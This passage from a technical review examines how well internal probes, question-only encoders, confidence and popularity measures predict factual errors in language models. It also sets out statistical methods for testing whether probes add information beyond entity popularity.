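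In both models, the inputs to an MLP layer also lined up less well with the main directions of its weights when the answer was an unassociated error. Cheang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had not learned enough about these people during training. But the people in unassociated errors were also much less popular, and the comparison does not hold popularity constant. The lower norms and weaker alignment could therefore reflect exposure, knowledge or both. (The evidence that frequent names have longer activation vectors in language models is itself weak, as described earlier.)

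The groups differed most clearly in their activations at the end of the prompt. Cheang and colleagues measured how similar these activations were within each group using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In early layers the average was about 0.9 for all three groups. By layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated errors. When little information from the name reaches the end of the prompt, the activation there depends mostly on the prompt's wording, which many questions share.

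They also calculated silhouette scores, which are near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping groups. The score for unassociated errors versus correct answers was 0.40 in Llama and 0.33 in Mistral. For associated errors versus correct answers, it was almost exactly 0 in both models.

A probe can detect a difference between two groups even when their silhouette score is close to 0, because the score uses every dimension of the activation and a difference in one dimension can have little effect on it. For example, if two groups differed by 0.7 standard deviations along one of 4,096 equally variable dimensions, the silhouette score would be close to 0, but a probe that found that dimension would have an AUROC of 0.69, equal to the last-token probe's result in Llama. The probes may also have missed part of the available signal because they were trained on only 2,000 examples.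 The results are good evidence that associated errors are much harder to detect, but weaker evidence about how much detection is possible.

### Training a model to refuse

Refusal tuning trains a model to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and another to refuse 1,000 that had led to associated errors. They also trained both copies on 1,000 correct answers so that the models would keep giving them. They then tested the copies on 200 new questions from each group.

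The copy trained on unassociated errors refused 82% of the test questions that had led to such errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those that the original model had answered correctly. The tuning therefore gave no protection against associated errors, since the model refused those questions no more often than ones it could answer.

We would expect this pattern if the model had learned to refuse when a name seemed unfamiliar, as the steering experiments with Gemma 2 also suggest. Neither the pattern nor those experiments show whether familiarity here means exposure or knowledge.

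The copy trained on associated errors refused only 33% of new questions that had led to associated errors and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated errors. The paper attributes this to the lack of a common pattern in the activations for associated errors. But the training used only one pass through 2,000 examples, and small adapters instead of full fine-tuning. A subtle distinction might need more data, so 33% may understate what refusal tuning could achieve.

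### Wrong associations in newer models

Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B are small and old by current standards. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that frontier models have stored nearly all the facts in its benchmark, so missing facts may cause a smaller share of frontier models' errors. The 16% share of associated errors in Llama is therefore a poor guide to the share in a 2026 model.

Strong associations still lead newer models to wrong answers. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models in eight configurations. Each of 2,925 questions described a scientist in terms that fitted two similar candidates, then added a fact that ruled out one of them. For example, a question described a physicist who did not formulate special relativity, and the model had to choose between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi. The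 model might still answer "Einstein" because its training text so often links him with the theory.

Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the models had to give only a name. In many of these errors, the model answered correctly when Hu and colleagues asked about the relevant facts separately. The questions were designed to trap models, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. But these errors are a particular problem for familiarity probes, because the model may be familiar with both scientists and may know the deciding fact. Even a perfect measure of its knowledge about each scientist would then predict a correct answer.

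Hu and colleagues also derive a theorem that the more frequent association determines the model's answer, assuming the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two candidates. That assumption already implies that the model ignores the deciding fact, so the theorem describes what happens in such cases but does not explain why a model would ignore that fact. The experiment did not measure how often each association occurred in the training text, most of which is secret for these models.

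Other work from 2026 supports the broader idea that false answers have several causes, although none of it directly replicates Cheang and colleagues' comparison. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) found different internal patterns for errors on two sets of questions. On TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions, errors coincided with weak checking of misleading premises and retrieved associations. On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, the parts of the model involved in retrieving facts were still active during errors but poorly coordinated. A model can therefore show signs of retrieval and still give a false answer, which fits the results for associated errors.

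*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) proposes changing keywords in the question to detect errors that come from wrong associations. If the model's answer depends on a link between a name and one word, changing that word should affect the answer. Unlike a familiarity score, this kind of test can give different results for two questions about the same person.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) divides errors by whether rewording the question fixes them. If an equivalent wording produces the right answer, the model must have had access to the fact, and the paper calls the original error a semantic illusion. It calls errors that persist under every wording confabulations. (Research on semantic entropy uses the same word for nearly the opposite, arbitrary errors that change from one sample to the next.)

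This division does not exactly match the one by Cheang and colleagues, since a strong wrong association might or might not survive rewording. But it doesn't require attention data, so it avoids the circularity in their labels. Researchers could calculate the AUROCs of page views and a subject probe separately for errors that rewording fixes and errors that it does not. If page views again failed on one kind of error while the probe kept some signal, the labels could no longer explain the probe's advantage.

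## Predicting errors from the question alone, and from popularity added to confidence

The subject probe for Llama 3 8B may have detected associated errors partly by identifying which relation the prompt asked about. That clue is in the prompt, so using it doesn't require looking inside Llama. In *Quantifying Self-Awareness of Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) argue that much of the success of error predictors comes from clues like this, and propose a way to measure how much.

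### Clues in the question

Some kinds of questions are easier than others. In Mintaka, a set of 20,000 questions written by crowdworkers, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 73% of yes-or-no questions but only 55% of questions asking for an entity. A predictor could use this difference just by recognizing yes-or-no questions.

Flawed answer keys also make some errors predictable from the question alone. ParaRel, a set of about 25,000 short factual prompts, accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field of work. He also worked in mathematics and medicine, but if Llama answers "mathematics", ParaRel counts it as false. A predictor can learn that answers about fields of work often count as false, which improves its score on ParaRel even if it has no information about Llama's knowledge of Bernoulli.

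### The Approximate Question-side Effect

Seo and colleagues first built an ordinary error predictor. They asked Llama 3 8B each question, recorded whether its answer was correct, and took the model's activation at the position where the answer begins. They then trained a small three-layer neural network to predict from this activation whether the answer would be correct.

For the control, they gave the same questions to sBERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters that turns sentences into vectors. A second network of the same design learned to predict from sBERT's vectors whether Llama would answer correctly. It never had access to Llama's activations, so it could only use what the encoder had extracted from the question. Its score is the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE), and Seo and colleagues attribute the rest to the model:

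model's contribution = AUROC of the probe − AQE

On ParaRel this difference is 0.888 − 0.826, or about 0.06. Brzezinka's classifier, trained on the spelling of names, was a narrower control of the same kind.

The AQE was between 0.67 and 0.83 on all six datasets. Seo and colleagues compared it with the probe on four of them: ParaRel, Mintaka, HotpotQA (questions that combine or compare facts) and Explain. They created Explain by asking for explanations of about 15,000 entities, such as Simone Biles or the Battle of Gettysburg. They also made a restricted version of each dataset with fewer clues. For ParaRel, Explain and Mintaka, they took the test questions from domains absent from the predictors' training data. They also removed yes-or-no and numerical questions from Mintaka, and questions that offer a choice between two answers from HotpotQA.

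The last column shows how much of the probe's improvement over guessing (0.5) the question-only predictor also achieved.

| Dataset | Question only (AQE) | Probe | Share from the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 84% |
| ParaRel, restricted | 0.576 | 0.703 | 37% |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 62% |
| Mintaka, restricted | 0.616 | 0.728 | 51% |
| HotpotQA | 0.701 | 0.806 | 66% |
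| HotpotQA, restricted | 0.554 | 0.732 | 23% |
| Explain | 0.694 | 0.847 | 56% |
| Explain, restricted | 0.619 | 0.686 | 64% |

(The paper also gives 0.684 for the full HotpotQA, but that is the figure for another dataset, HaluEval, and probably a copying error.)

In every full dataset, the question alone was therefore enough to achieve more than half of the probe's improvement over guessing. The results for Llama 3 70B were similar, and on ParaRel the share was higher, at 90%.

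Explain is the most relevant dataset for familiarity probes because its prompts differ only in the entity's name. The probe's lead over the question-only predictor was largest there, at 0.15, but fell to 0.07 when the predictors were trained on books, films, music and sports and tested on history, geography, politics and video games. If the lead had come from a general signal of Llama's knowledge, most of it should have remained after the change of domain. Part of the drop may be due to having less training data, since leaving out half of the domains also removed about half of the training examples.

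A much simpler signal sometimes worked better than the probe in new domains. Seo and colleagues told Llama to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. This score reached an AUROC of 0.731 on the restricted ParaRel and 0.755 on the restricted Mintaka, against 0.703 and 0.728 for the probe. It did worse on Explain, where a one-word answer makes little sense. On ParaRel, a predictor that used both the activations and the token probabilities reached 0.761, so the probe did not capture all the information available from Llama.

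### Why the subtraction can mislead

In three of the four datasets, the gap between the probe and the AQE was larger in the restricted version. Seo and colleagues conclude that probes rely more on information about the model when the question offers fewer clues. However, the gap can also grow because AUROCs are not additive.

Suppose one signal comes from the question and another from the model, each with an AUROC of 0.76. If both are normally distributed and independent of each other among right answers and among wrong ones, the best combination of the two reaches 0.84. Subtracting the question's AUROC from this leaves 0.08 for the model's signal, although that signal alone is 0.26 better than guessing. If the question's signal weakens to 0.57 and the model's stays the same, the combination reaches 0.77 and the difference grows to 0.20.

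The same assumptions allow an estimate of how strong the model's signal was in each test. Convert each AUROC to z, the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the curve below it, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes 1. Then

z² of both signals = z² of the question's signal + z² of the model's signal

For the full ParaRel, z is 1.21 for the probe and 0.94 for the question alone. That leaves √(1.21² − 0.94²) = 0.76 for the model's signal, or an AUROC of about 0.78. For the restricted version, the signal's AUROC is about 0.69. So the model's signal probably became weaker in new domains, although the AUROC gap between the probe and the question alone grew from 0.06 to 0.13. The calculation gives a weaker signal in the restricted version of all four datasets.

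Real signals are unlikely to be independent, and overlap makes the subtraction even less informative because it credits everything the signals share to the question. If the two signals of 0.76 had a correlation of 0.5 among right answers and among wrong ones, their combination would reach 0.79, and the credit for the model's signal would shrink to 0.03. The subtraction is a useful measure of what the probe adds to prediction from the question alone, but a small result does not mean that the probe detects little about the model.

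### What the text encoder may know

Seo and colleagues assume, without testing it, that sBERT is too small to hold much factual knowledge, so its vectors describe only the question. But an encoder could learn from its training text that Winston Churchill is famous without storing many facts about him, and that would help it predict Llama's answers. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, vectors from embedding models predicted what Llama would judge correctly, which shows that information of this general kind can be quite powerful.

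An encoder's familiarity with famous names is an advantage if the control is meant to find what a probe adds to popularity, though it could be a flaw in a control with a different purpose. Seo and colleagues define question-side information as anything that different models can share, such as a question's domain, and an entity's popularity fits that definition.

The more serious problem is that sBERT probably captures fame only roughly. It may separate Churchill from a village councillor but not a minor novelist from an even more obscure one. Any popularity information it misses remains in the probe's lead over the question-only predictor and is counted as information about the model. This could account for most of the probe's 0.15 lead on Explain. Seo and colleagues did not add page views or mention counts to the question-only predictor, which would have shown how much of the lead remained.

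Llama may also capture more of a question's meaning than a small encoder does. One Mintaka question is who directed *Goodfellas* and attended New York University's film school. Llama's activations might indicate how difficult such a question is for any model, while sBERT's vector might indicate only that it is about film. Activations from another language model of similar size would be a stricter control.

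### Confidence and popularity in six models

Seo and colleagues treat confidence as mostly free of question-side information, because a single number can hardly describe a question's topic. But a single number can still rise and fall with popularity. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, measured this relationship and then tested whether popularity improves error prediction when the model's confidence is already available. (The first version, from May 2025, had the title *How Knowledge Popularity Influences and Enhances LLM Knowledge Boundary Perception*.)

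The experiments used three datasets built from Wikidata, each with one kind of question: who directed a film (10,964 questions), who performed a song (2,157) and where a basketball player was born (13,309). The models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B, three sizes of Qwen2.5 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Confidence was the average probability of the tokens in the answer. For example, a two-token answer with token probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 has a confidence of 0.75.

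The models were often far too confident. Qwen2.5 7B answered 12% of the song questions correctly with an average confidence of 0.79.

Ni and colleagues measured the popularity of the question's subject and of the model's answer by the number of Wikipedia language editions that have a page about each. They also counted the Wikipedia documents that mention both. Because this co-occurrence count uses the model's answer instead of the correct one, it can help even when nobody has checked the answer.

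For films and songs, confidence correlated more strongly with the co-occurrence count than with the subject's popularity in all six models. For basketball players, confidence correlated more strongly with popularity in all three models tested. The table gives partial Spearman correlations, each controlling for the other two measures.

| Correlation with confidence | Films | Songs | Basketball players |
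|---|---|---|---|
| Subject's popularity | 0.09 to 0.14 | 0.04 to 0.15 | 0.15 to 0.26 |
| Answer's popularity | −0.01 to 0.24 | 0.03 to 0.24 | −0.18 to 0.13 |
| Co-occurrence | 0.17 to 0.60 | 0.36 to 0.61 | −0.04 to 0.19 |

(The ranges for basketball players cover only three models, because the Qwen2.5 models answered fewer than 8% of those questions correctly.)

Confidence also correlated with co-occurrence among wrong answers about films and songs, with correlations ranging from 0.14 to 0.66. This fits Cheang and colleagues' account of associated errors, such as "Chicago" for Obama. The problem persisted in larger models. For films, the correlation among wrong answers was 0.20 in the 7B version of Qwen2.5 and 0.23 in the 32B version.

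Ni and colleagues also claim that when models make mistakes, they tend to name entities more popular than the correct answer. The evidence for this is weaker. In the five open models, between 44% and 64% of wrong answers about films and songs were more popular than the correct answer. Choosing a random director from the dataset would give about 50%. The tendency is clearer for birthplaces, where 69% to 79% of wrong answers were more popular, probably because models guess large cities.

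### Adding popularity to confidence

Ni and colleagues trained a small neural network to use a language model's confidence in an answer, along with one or more popularity measures, to predict whether the answer was correct. They fitted it on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. If a language model got fewer than 25% or more than 75% of a dataset right, they discarded some of its right or wrong answers, whichever were more common, to balance the two. The table shows the percentage of answers that each method correctly classified as right or wrong, averaged over the six language models. Always predicting the more common outcome would score roughly 55% on average, judging by the published counts.

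| Signals | Films | Songs | Basketball players | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 81.9 | 80.7 | 68.7 | 77.1 |
| Subject's popularity | 70.3 | 68.3 | 55.0 | 64.5 |
| Co-occurrence | 87.6 | 87.3 | 62.0 | 79.0 |
| Confidence and subject's popularity | 83.2 | 81.8 | 68.7 | 77.9 |
| Confidence and answer's popularity | 82.7 | 81.9 | 71.6 | 78.7 |
| Confidence and co-occurrence | 89.5 | 88.4 | 69.9 | 82.6 |
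| Confidence and all three measures | 91.4 | 88.0 | 71.8 | 83.7 |
| Confidence and the model's own estimates of all three | 83.5 | 83.6 | 70.0 | 79.0 |

Adding the co-occurrence count to confidence raised the average by 5.5 percentage points. It also raised the AUROC to 0.877, from 0.840 for a network of the same design that used only confidence. The gain was similar when the data kept its original mix of right and wrong answers instead of being balanced, with the AUROC rising from 0.835 to 0.876. When Ni and colleagues trained the network on one model and applied it to another, adding co-occurrence still raised the AUROC from 0.830 to 0.861.

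The headline result overstates how much popularity helps, because most of the improvement comes from correcting the models' general overconfidence, which does not require popularity. Average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254 when the network used all three measures. Isotonic regression, a standard method that rescales confidence alone, lowered it to 0.305. It left the share of correctly classified answers unchanged, because rescaling hardly affects how answers rank by confidence.

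### Co-occurrence as a fact check

The gain from co-occurrence probably has little to do with popularity. A film's Wikipedia article normally names the director, so if the model's answer never appears in the same document as the film, it is very probably wrong, however famous either is. For Llama 3 8B, the median count was 11 documents for right answers about films and zero for wrong ones. Ni and colleagues also entered a zero for any name they could not find in Wikidata or Wikipedia, so a zero could also mean that the model had invented the director.

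Using the count amounts to looking up the answer in the source the question came from. The count improved predictions most for films and songs, where this check works well. It added only 1.2 points for birthplaces. A player's article can mention many cities besides the place of birth, so a wrong city often appears with the player too.

Ni and colleagues found further evidence that co-occurrence is useful when they compared answers given with similar confidence. At every level of confidence, right answers about films had higher co-occurrence counts than wrong ones, by about 10 to 16 documents on average in the open models. The answer's popularity alone was almost the same for right and wrong answers, as one would expect if co-occurrence counts help because they are evidence for the fact itself rather than a measure of fame.

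The version with the models' own estimates avoids this problem because it involves no lookup. The researchers asked each model how familiar it was with the subject, its own answer and the relationship between them. Adding these estimates to confidence raised the average by 1.9 points, less than a third of the gain from the external counts. Results varied by model. On films, Qwen2.5 7B gained 4.8 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 3.4. Each figure comes from one random split, and some song test sets had only about 150 answers, which gives a margin of error of about 6 points.

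The small gain could mean that the models' estimates are poor, or that confidence already contains most of the same information. Mozafari and colleagues found that OLMo's judgments followed exposure more closely than page views did, at least for rare entities, which makes the second explanation more plausible. Even the small gain may not come from popularity, because asking a model how familiar it is with the relationship between a film and a director is close to asking whether its answer is right.

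### What each signal adds to the other

Subject popularity is the fairest comparison for a familiarity probe because it describes only the entity in the question. Alone, it classified 64.5% of answers correctly. Adding confidence raised this to 77.9%, a gain of 13.4 points, whereas adding subject popularity to confidence gained only 0.8 points. Confidence therefore contained nearly all the information about errors that subject popularity did, and much more.

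Clues about the type of question can't explain this difference, because each dataset asks for only one relation. Yes-or-no questions and differences in difficulty between relations inflated the scores in Seo and colleagues' datasets, but they don't affect the scores here. In that respect, Ni and colleagues' result is better evidence that a model's internal state helps predict errors beyond what the entity's popularity reveals.

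The number of language editions is a crude measure of popularity. For the questions that GPT-3.5 Turbo answered correctly, the median was 22 for films and 9 for basketball players, which means many subjects must have had nearly the same score. A direct count of mentions in the training text might have improved on confidence alone by more than 0.8 points. Ni and colleagues' measure of confidence was also fairly crude. Seo and colleagues show that the later tokens of a name can have probabilities close to 1 even when the name is wrong. After Llama had begun a wrong answer with "Harry Potter", it completed the book's title with near certainty. Averaging over all tokens therefore makes wrong answers with long names look too confident, and popularity might have added even less to a better measure.

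The result does not carry over directly to familiarity probes. Confidence depends on the answer the model gave, whereas a familiarity probe uses only the film's name, so its score should overlap more with popularity. Ni and colleagues left out methods that use activations because they wanted signals that work without access to a model's internals. Seo and colleagues used activations but had no measure of popularity, so neither experiment combined activations and popularity in one predictor.

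## How to test whether a probe adds anything to popularity

A probe has incremental value if adding its score to a predictor that already uses popularity improves the prediction of errors. Most experiments so far have not combined the two signals in one predictor, so they could not measure this.

| Study | What the signal had to predict | Cases left out | Popularity measure | Signal and popularity combined? |
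|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and colleagues | Known or unknown entity | Entities with exactly one right attribute | None | No |
| Gottesman and Geva | Share of right answers about an entity | None | Raw page views | No |
| *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* | Right answer or one kind of error | The other kind of error | Page views, by rank | No |
| Ni and colleagues | Right or wrong answer | Surplus right or wrong answers in lopsided datasets | Language editions, co-occurrence | Yes, with confidence |
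| *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* | Mostly right or mostly wrong answers | Fabricated entities | Logarithm of page views | Yes, with a probe |

### Why page views look weak in one study and strong in another

Gottesman and Geva found that page views correlated only weakly with accuracy (about 0.3) and concluded that page views often fail to predict results for single entities. Cheang and colleagues used page views to detect one kind of error and got an AUROC of 0.87. Much of this difference comes from how the two groups set up the comparison.

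One difference is the statistic. In the earlier example with 500 questions, raw page views have a correlation of 0.34 with right answers, and their logarithm has a correlation of 0.44. The AUROC is 0.76 for both, because it depends only on the order of the entities, which the logarithm doesn't change. The same page views and answers can therefore give a correlation that sounds weak and an AUROC that sounds fairly strong.

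The choice of cases matters at least as much. Suppose log page views and accuracy are normally distributed across entities, with a correlation of 0.5. The AUROC of page views then depends on which entities we compare:

| Groups compared | AUROC of page views |
|---|---|
| Above and below median accuracy | 0.73 |
| Top and bottom quarter | 0.84 |
| Top and bottom tenth | 0.92 |

Gottesman and Geva predicted graded accuracy for every entity. Cheang and colleagues compared right answers only with unassociated errors, which raised the AUROC for Llama from about 0.81 to 0.87.

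Selection can affect probe scores in the same way. In a pilot on 336 real Polish names, half of them well known and half obscure, Brzezinka found an average Spearman correlation of 0.75 between familiarity scores and page views across six models. When he sampled names evenly across ten levels of popularity, no model exceeded 0.57.

A fair test therefore has to compare the probe and page views using the same entities, outcome and statistic. There are then four common ways to measure what the probe adds to page views.

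### Partial correlation

A partial correlation measures how closely the probe score s follows accuracy y once we have removed what popularity p predicts about each of them:

r(s,y | p) = (r(s,y) − r(s,p) × r(y,p)) / √((1 − r(s,p)²)(1 − r(y,p)²))

Suppose the score has a correlation of 0.60 with accuracy, and popularity has a correlation of 0.50 with both. The partial correlation is (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.47. We would get the same number by fitting one straight line to predict the score from popularity and another to predict accuracy from popularity, then correlating the residuals.

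The method needs only three published correlations, but it removes only linear relationships, so with raw page views, much of the effect of popularity would remain. Using ranks solves this problem for any relationship that consistently rises or falls, which is why Ni and colleagues used partial Spearman correlations. They also used these correlations to study accuracy, and found that it was more closely related to how often the subject and the correct answer occur together than to the popularity of either one.

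Two related quantities can have a partial correlation near zero if one of them barely varies in the sample. Ni and colleagues found only weak correlations between popularity and confidence among correct answers, probably because nearly all of those answers had high confidence. A probe tested only on famous entities could look useless for the same reason.

### Nested logistic models

When each outcome is simply right or wrong, logistic regression is a more natural choice. We fit two models of the probability P of a wrong answer, where the second contains everything in the first plus the probe score:

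log(P/(1 − P)) = a + b × log(views) + c × type

log(P/(1 − P)) = a + b × log(views) + c × type + d × score

Each model has a log-likelihood L, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to the outcomes that occurred. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 2(L₂ − L₁). If the score adds nothing and the sample is large, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.

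Suppose adding the probe to a popularity-only model raises the log-likelihood for 400 entities from −200 to −196. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 8 and the p-value is 0.005, but the model with the probe makes each observed outcome only e^(4/400), or about 1.01, times as probable on average. With 4,000 entities and the same average improvement, the statistic would be 80. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the improvement is not due to chance, but it does not show that the improvement is large enough to be useful.

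The test also depends on the first model correctly describing how accuracy changes with popularity. If accuracy stays flat up to 1,000 page views and then rises steeply, a straight line in log views fits badly. A probe that tracked only popularity could then improve the fit by following the bend. Using popularity bands or a flexible curve in both models removes this advantage.

Brzezinka compared nested models for Bielik 11B and Qwen3 14B, and adding the probe scores improved on popularity alone for both. He also reports that a gate using the probe outperformed one using popularity alone in Bielik, with areas under the risk-coverage curve (AURCs) of "0.662 vs. 0.606". A lower AURC is better, so the figures in that order favour popularity. Either the order or the conclusion is wrong, so this comparison should not count as evidence for the probe.

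### The gain in held-out AUROC

A developer mostly wants to know how much better the errors in new questions can be predicted. The direct measure is

gain = AUROC(popularity + score) − AUROC(popularity)

with both terms calculated on entities that played no part in the training.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, used this design to find out what hidden states (activations) add to information available from a model's output. Their baseline had no measure of popularity, but the procedure would be the same with one. Applied to a familiarity probe, it has four steps:

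1. Divide the entities into five parts and set one aside for testing.
2. Divide the other four parts again, and score each entity with a probe trained on the rest.
3. Use these scores, together with popularity, to train the combined predictor.
4. Retrain the probe on all four parts, score the test entities and apply the combined predictor.

Repeating this with each part as the test set gives a prediction for every entity. The second step matters because a probe can partly memorize its training labels. A combined predictor trained on memorized scores would give the probe too much weight on new entities.

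Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the models had to recall the identifier of an attack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as an error if it contained an invented identifier. Hidden states added 0.002 and 0.004 to the AUROC. The identifier alone predicted Qwen's errors with an AUROC of 0.98, partly because the same identifiers could appear in both the training and test data. This left almost no room for improvement, whatever information the hidden states contained. On the other task, which used multiple-choice questions, the gains were 0.029 and 0.060.

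The gain depends heavily on what the baseline contains. When Li and colleagues added the full text of the response to the baseline, Llama's gain on multiple-choice questions fell from 0.060 to 0.039. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a larger drop on one set of reasoning problems. Hidden states improved on a baseline of log-probabilities by 0.153, but by only about 0.05 when the baseline also included features of the question.

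Fitting the baseline with a weak model can also inflate the probe's gain. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe for the smaller of two models added 0.037 to a text baseline with an AUROC of 0.778. That baseline used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Logistic regression on the same text features reached only 0.755. If logistic regression had been the baseline, some of that 0.023 difference might have been counted as part of the probe's gain.

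Confidence intervals should be calculated with the entity as the unit, because all questions about an entity share its score. Li and colleagues, who had several responses per prompt, resampled whole groups. If each entity has five questions and outcomes for the same entity have a correlation of 0.25, the variance of an estimated effect is about 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2 times as large as with independent questions. An interval that ignores the grouping is then about 30% too narrow.

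### Matching within popularity bins

Matching compares only entities with similar popularity, like the two footballers in the earlier example. The matched AUROC uses only pairs of a known and an unknown entity from the same popularity bin, with ties counting as half.

This method needs no assumption about the shape of the relationship between popularity and accuracy. Its main drawback is that it discards data. In the example with 500 questions, the 175 right and 325 wrong answers make 56,875 pairs, but only 9,125 (16%) have the same number of page views. The least popular level supplies 475 of these matched pairs because it has only five right answers. We would therefore learn little about the long tail from an average over all the matched pairs.

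Binning also leaves some differences in popularity within each bin. If log page views are normally distributed, three bins with equal numbers of entities remove 79% of the variance, and five remove 90%. Narrower bins remove more but may contain only right or only wrong answers. Bielik 11B answered correctly 6% of the time in the lowest of Brzezinka's ten groups, which had only 24 test entities, so there would be hardly any known entities to match there.

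*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a hidden-state probe with the best prompt-based predictor within broad categories of question. The probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate over all the questions and 2.5 points less accurate among obscure items, but both differences were within the noise. The paper did not combine the two predictors in this comparison, so the probe could still have added something to the prompt-based one.

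### Residual confounding

All four methods control for the available popularity measure, which is usually not exposure itself. Any effect of exposure that this measure doesn't capture remains as residual confounding. In the earlier calculation for Bielik, this confounding made a probe that detected only exposure seem to add information beyond page views. The size of the confounding depends on how closely the popularity measure follows exposure.

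Suppose true exposure correlates at 0.7 with both the probe score and accuracy, and nothing else connects the score to accuracy. The score and accuracy then correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Controlling for true exposure would reduce this correlation to zero.

Now suppose we control for page views instead, and they have a correlation of 0.75 with exposure. Their correlation with both the score and accuracy is 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525, so the partial correlation is

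(0.49 − 0.525²) / (1 − 0.525²) = 0.214/0.724 = 0.30

If page views have a correlation of only 0.10 with exposure, their correlation with the other two is 0.07, and the partial correlation is

(0.49 − 0.07²) / (1 − 0.07²) = 0.485/0.995 = 0.49

Controlling for such a poor measure does almost nothing. Even a good measure leaves some of the effect:

| Correlation between page views and exposure | Spurious partial correlation |
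|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.10 | 0.49 |

The calculation assumes that all the relationships are linear and that the error in using page views to measure exposure is unrelated to the score and to accuracy. The second assumption could easily fail. If facts about people with many page views are easier for models to learn, perhaps because their biographies are better written, page views would help predict accuracy even among people with equal exposure. The spurious correlation would then differ from the calculated value.

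The values 0.75 and 0.10 are close to the correlations that Mozafari and colleagues found for all their selected entities and for the rare ones alone. But the last row of the table doesn't apply directly to rare entities, because it assumes that exposure still has a correlation of 0.7 with the score and accuracy. That is unlikely in a group with little variation in exposure. If exposure had only a tenth of its overall variance there, and everything else stayed the same, the score and accuracy would have a correlation of 0.09 before any control. Page views are a poor control for rare entities, but there may also be less confounding to remove.

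The other methods have the same weakness. In the example with a correlation of 0.75, suppose an answer counts as right when accuracy is above the median. Page views alone would predict right answers with an AUROC of 0.74, and adding the probe would raise it to 0.77. This gain of 0.03 is similar to some of the gains in the studies of hidden states above, but here it comes entirely from exposure. A larger sample would only make the gain more statistically significant.

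We can turn the calculation around to find how good page views would have to be to rule out this explanation. Under the same assumptions, exposure alone could account for the whole link between score and accuracy if the correlation between page views and exposure were

√(r(s,p) × r(y,p) / r(s,y))

In the first partial-correlation example, exposure could leave nothing for the probe to explain if its true correlation with page views is at most √(0.50 × 0.50/0.60), or 0.65. If that correlation is 0.75, exposure cannot explain everything, and the corrected partial correlation is 0.28 instead of 0.47. This calculation requires the correlation between the probe score and popularity.

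Using several popularity measures helps if their errors differ. Controlling for two measures with independent errors, each with a correlation of 0.75 with exposure, would reduce the spurious partial correlation from 0.30 to 0.21. Page views and the number of verified facts that point to an entity may be a suitable pair, since their Spearman correlation was only 0.24 in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*. However, a low correlation can also mean that one of the measures has little to do with exposure.

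### Exact counts and forgotten facts

Name counts from an open training corpus control for exposure more directly than page views do. A basic study would train a probe on an OLMo model, count the names in that model's training text, and put the probe's score, page views and name counts into nested statistical models. Ambiguous names would still cause errors, but the counts should be much closer to true exposure than page views are.

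The *LMEnt* models allow a sharper test. Gottesman and colleagues released about 4,000 saved copies from training, with a record of the entities mentioned at each step. They tested the 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps. It forgot 5.2% of the facts it had seen at least 1,000 times since the previous test, and learned 8% of those it had seen only 1 to 10 times.

Forgetting can be used to tell knowledge from exposure, because a model can lose facts about an entity during training but the total number of mentions it has seen can never fall. If the model forgets several facts about a novelist between two checkpoints, a score that reflects knowledge should drop, while one that reflects total exposure should stay the same or rise.

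A model may lose a single answer only because two possible answers had almost equal probabilities, so entities that lose several facts would be more informative. The effect of old mentions on the activations may also fade, which would lower the score of a probe that detects recent exposure. Comparing novelists who have the same recent mentions, when the model has lost facts about only some of them, would reduce this problem.

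### The same entities in different models

When two models process the same names, we can subtract one model's score from the other's for each entity and fit

score difference = a + b × accuracy difference + c × difference in log mentions

Page views, entity type and spelling are the same for both models, so they cancel out unless their effects differ between the models. If b is above zero, the model with more knowledge of an entity also tends to have a higher probe score for it, after accounting for how often the name appeared in each model's training data. The scores must be on a common scale, such as each entity's rank within each model.

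PLLuM 12B and the Mistral NeMo model it came from would be a good pair to compare, since they share an architecture and a tokenizer. Brzezinka did not relate changes in individual entities' scores to changes in accuracy. The regression would also need mention counts for both training corpora, or at least for the Polish text added later.

Models from one family share much of their training, as Brzezinka acknowledges, so many models from a few families provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models. In Brzezinka's study, all seven Polish-adapted models had a stronger average link between score and page views than any of the other five models. There are 792 ways to label seven of twelve models as Polish, so the chance of this result under random labelling is 1/792, or 0.0013. But if the four families are treated as the units, there are only six ways to label two of them as Polish,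 so the lowest possible p-value is 1/6, or 0.17.

### Setting exposure during training

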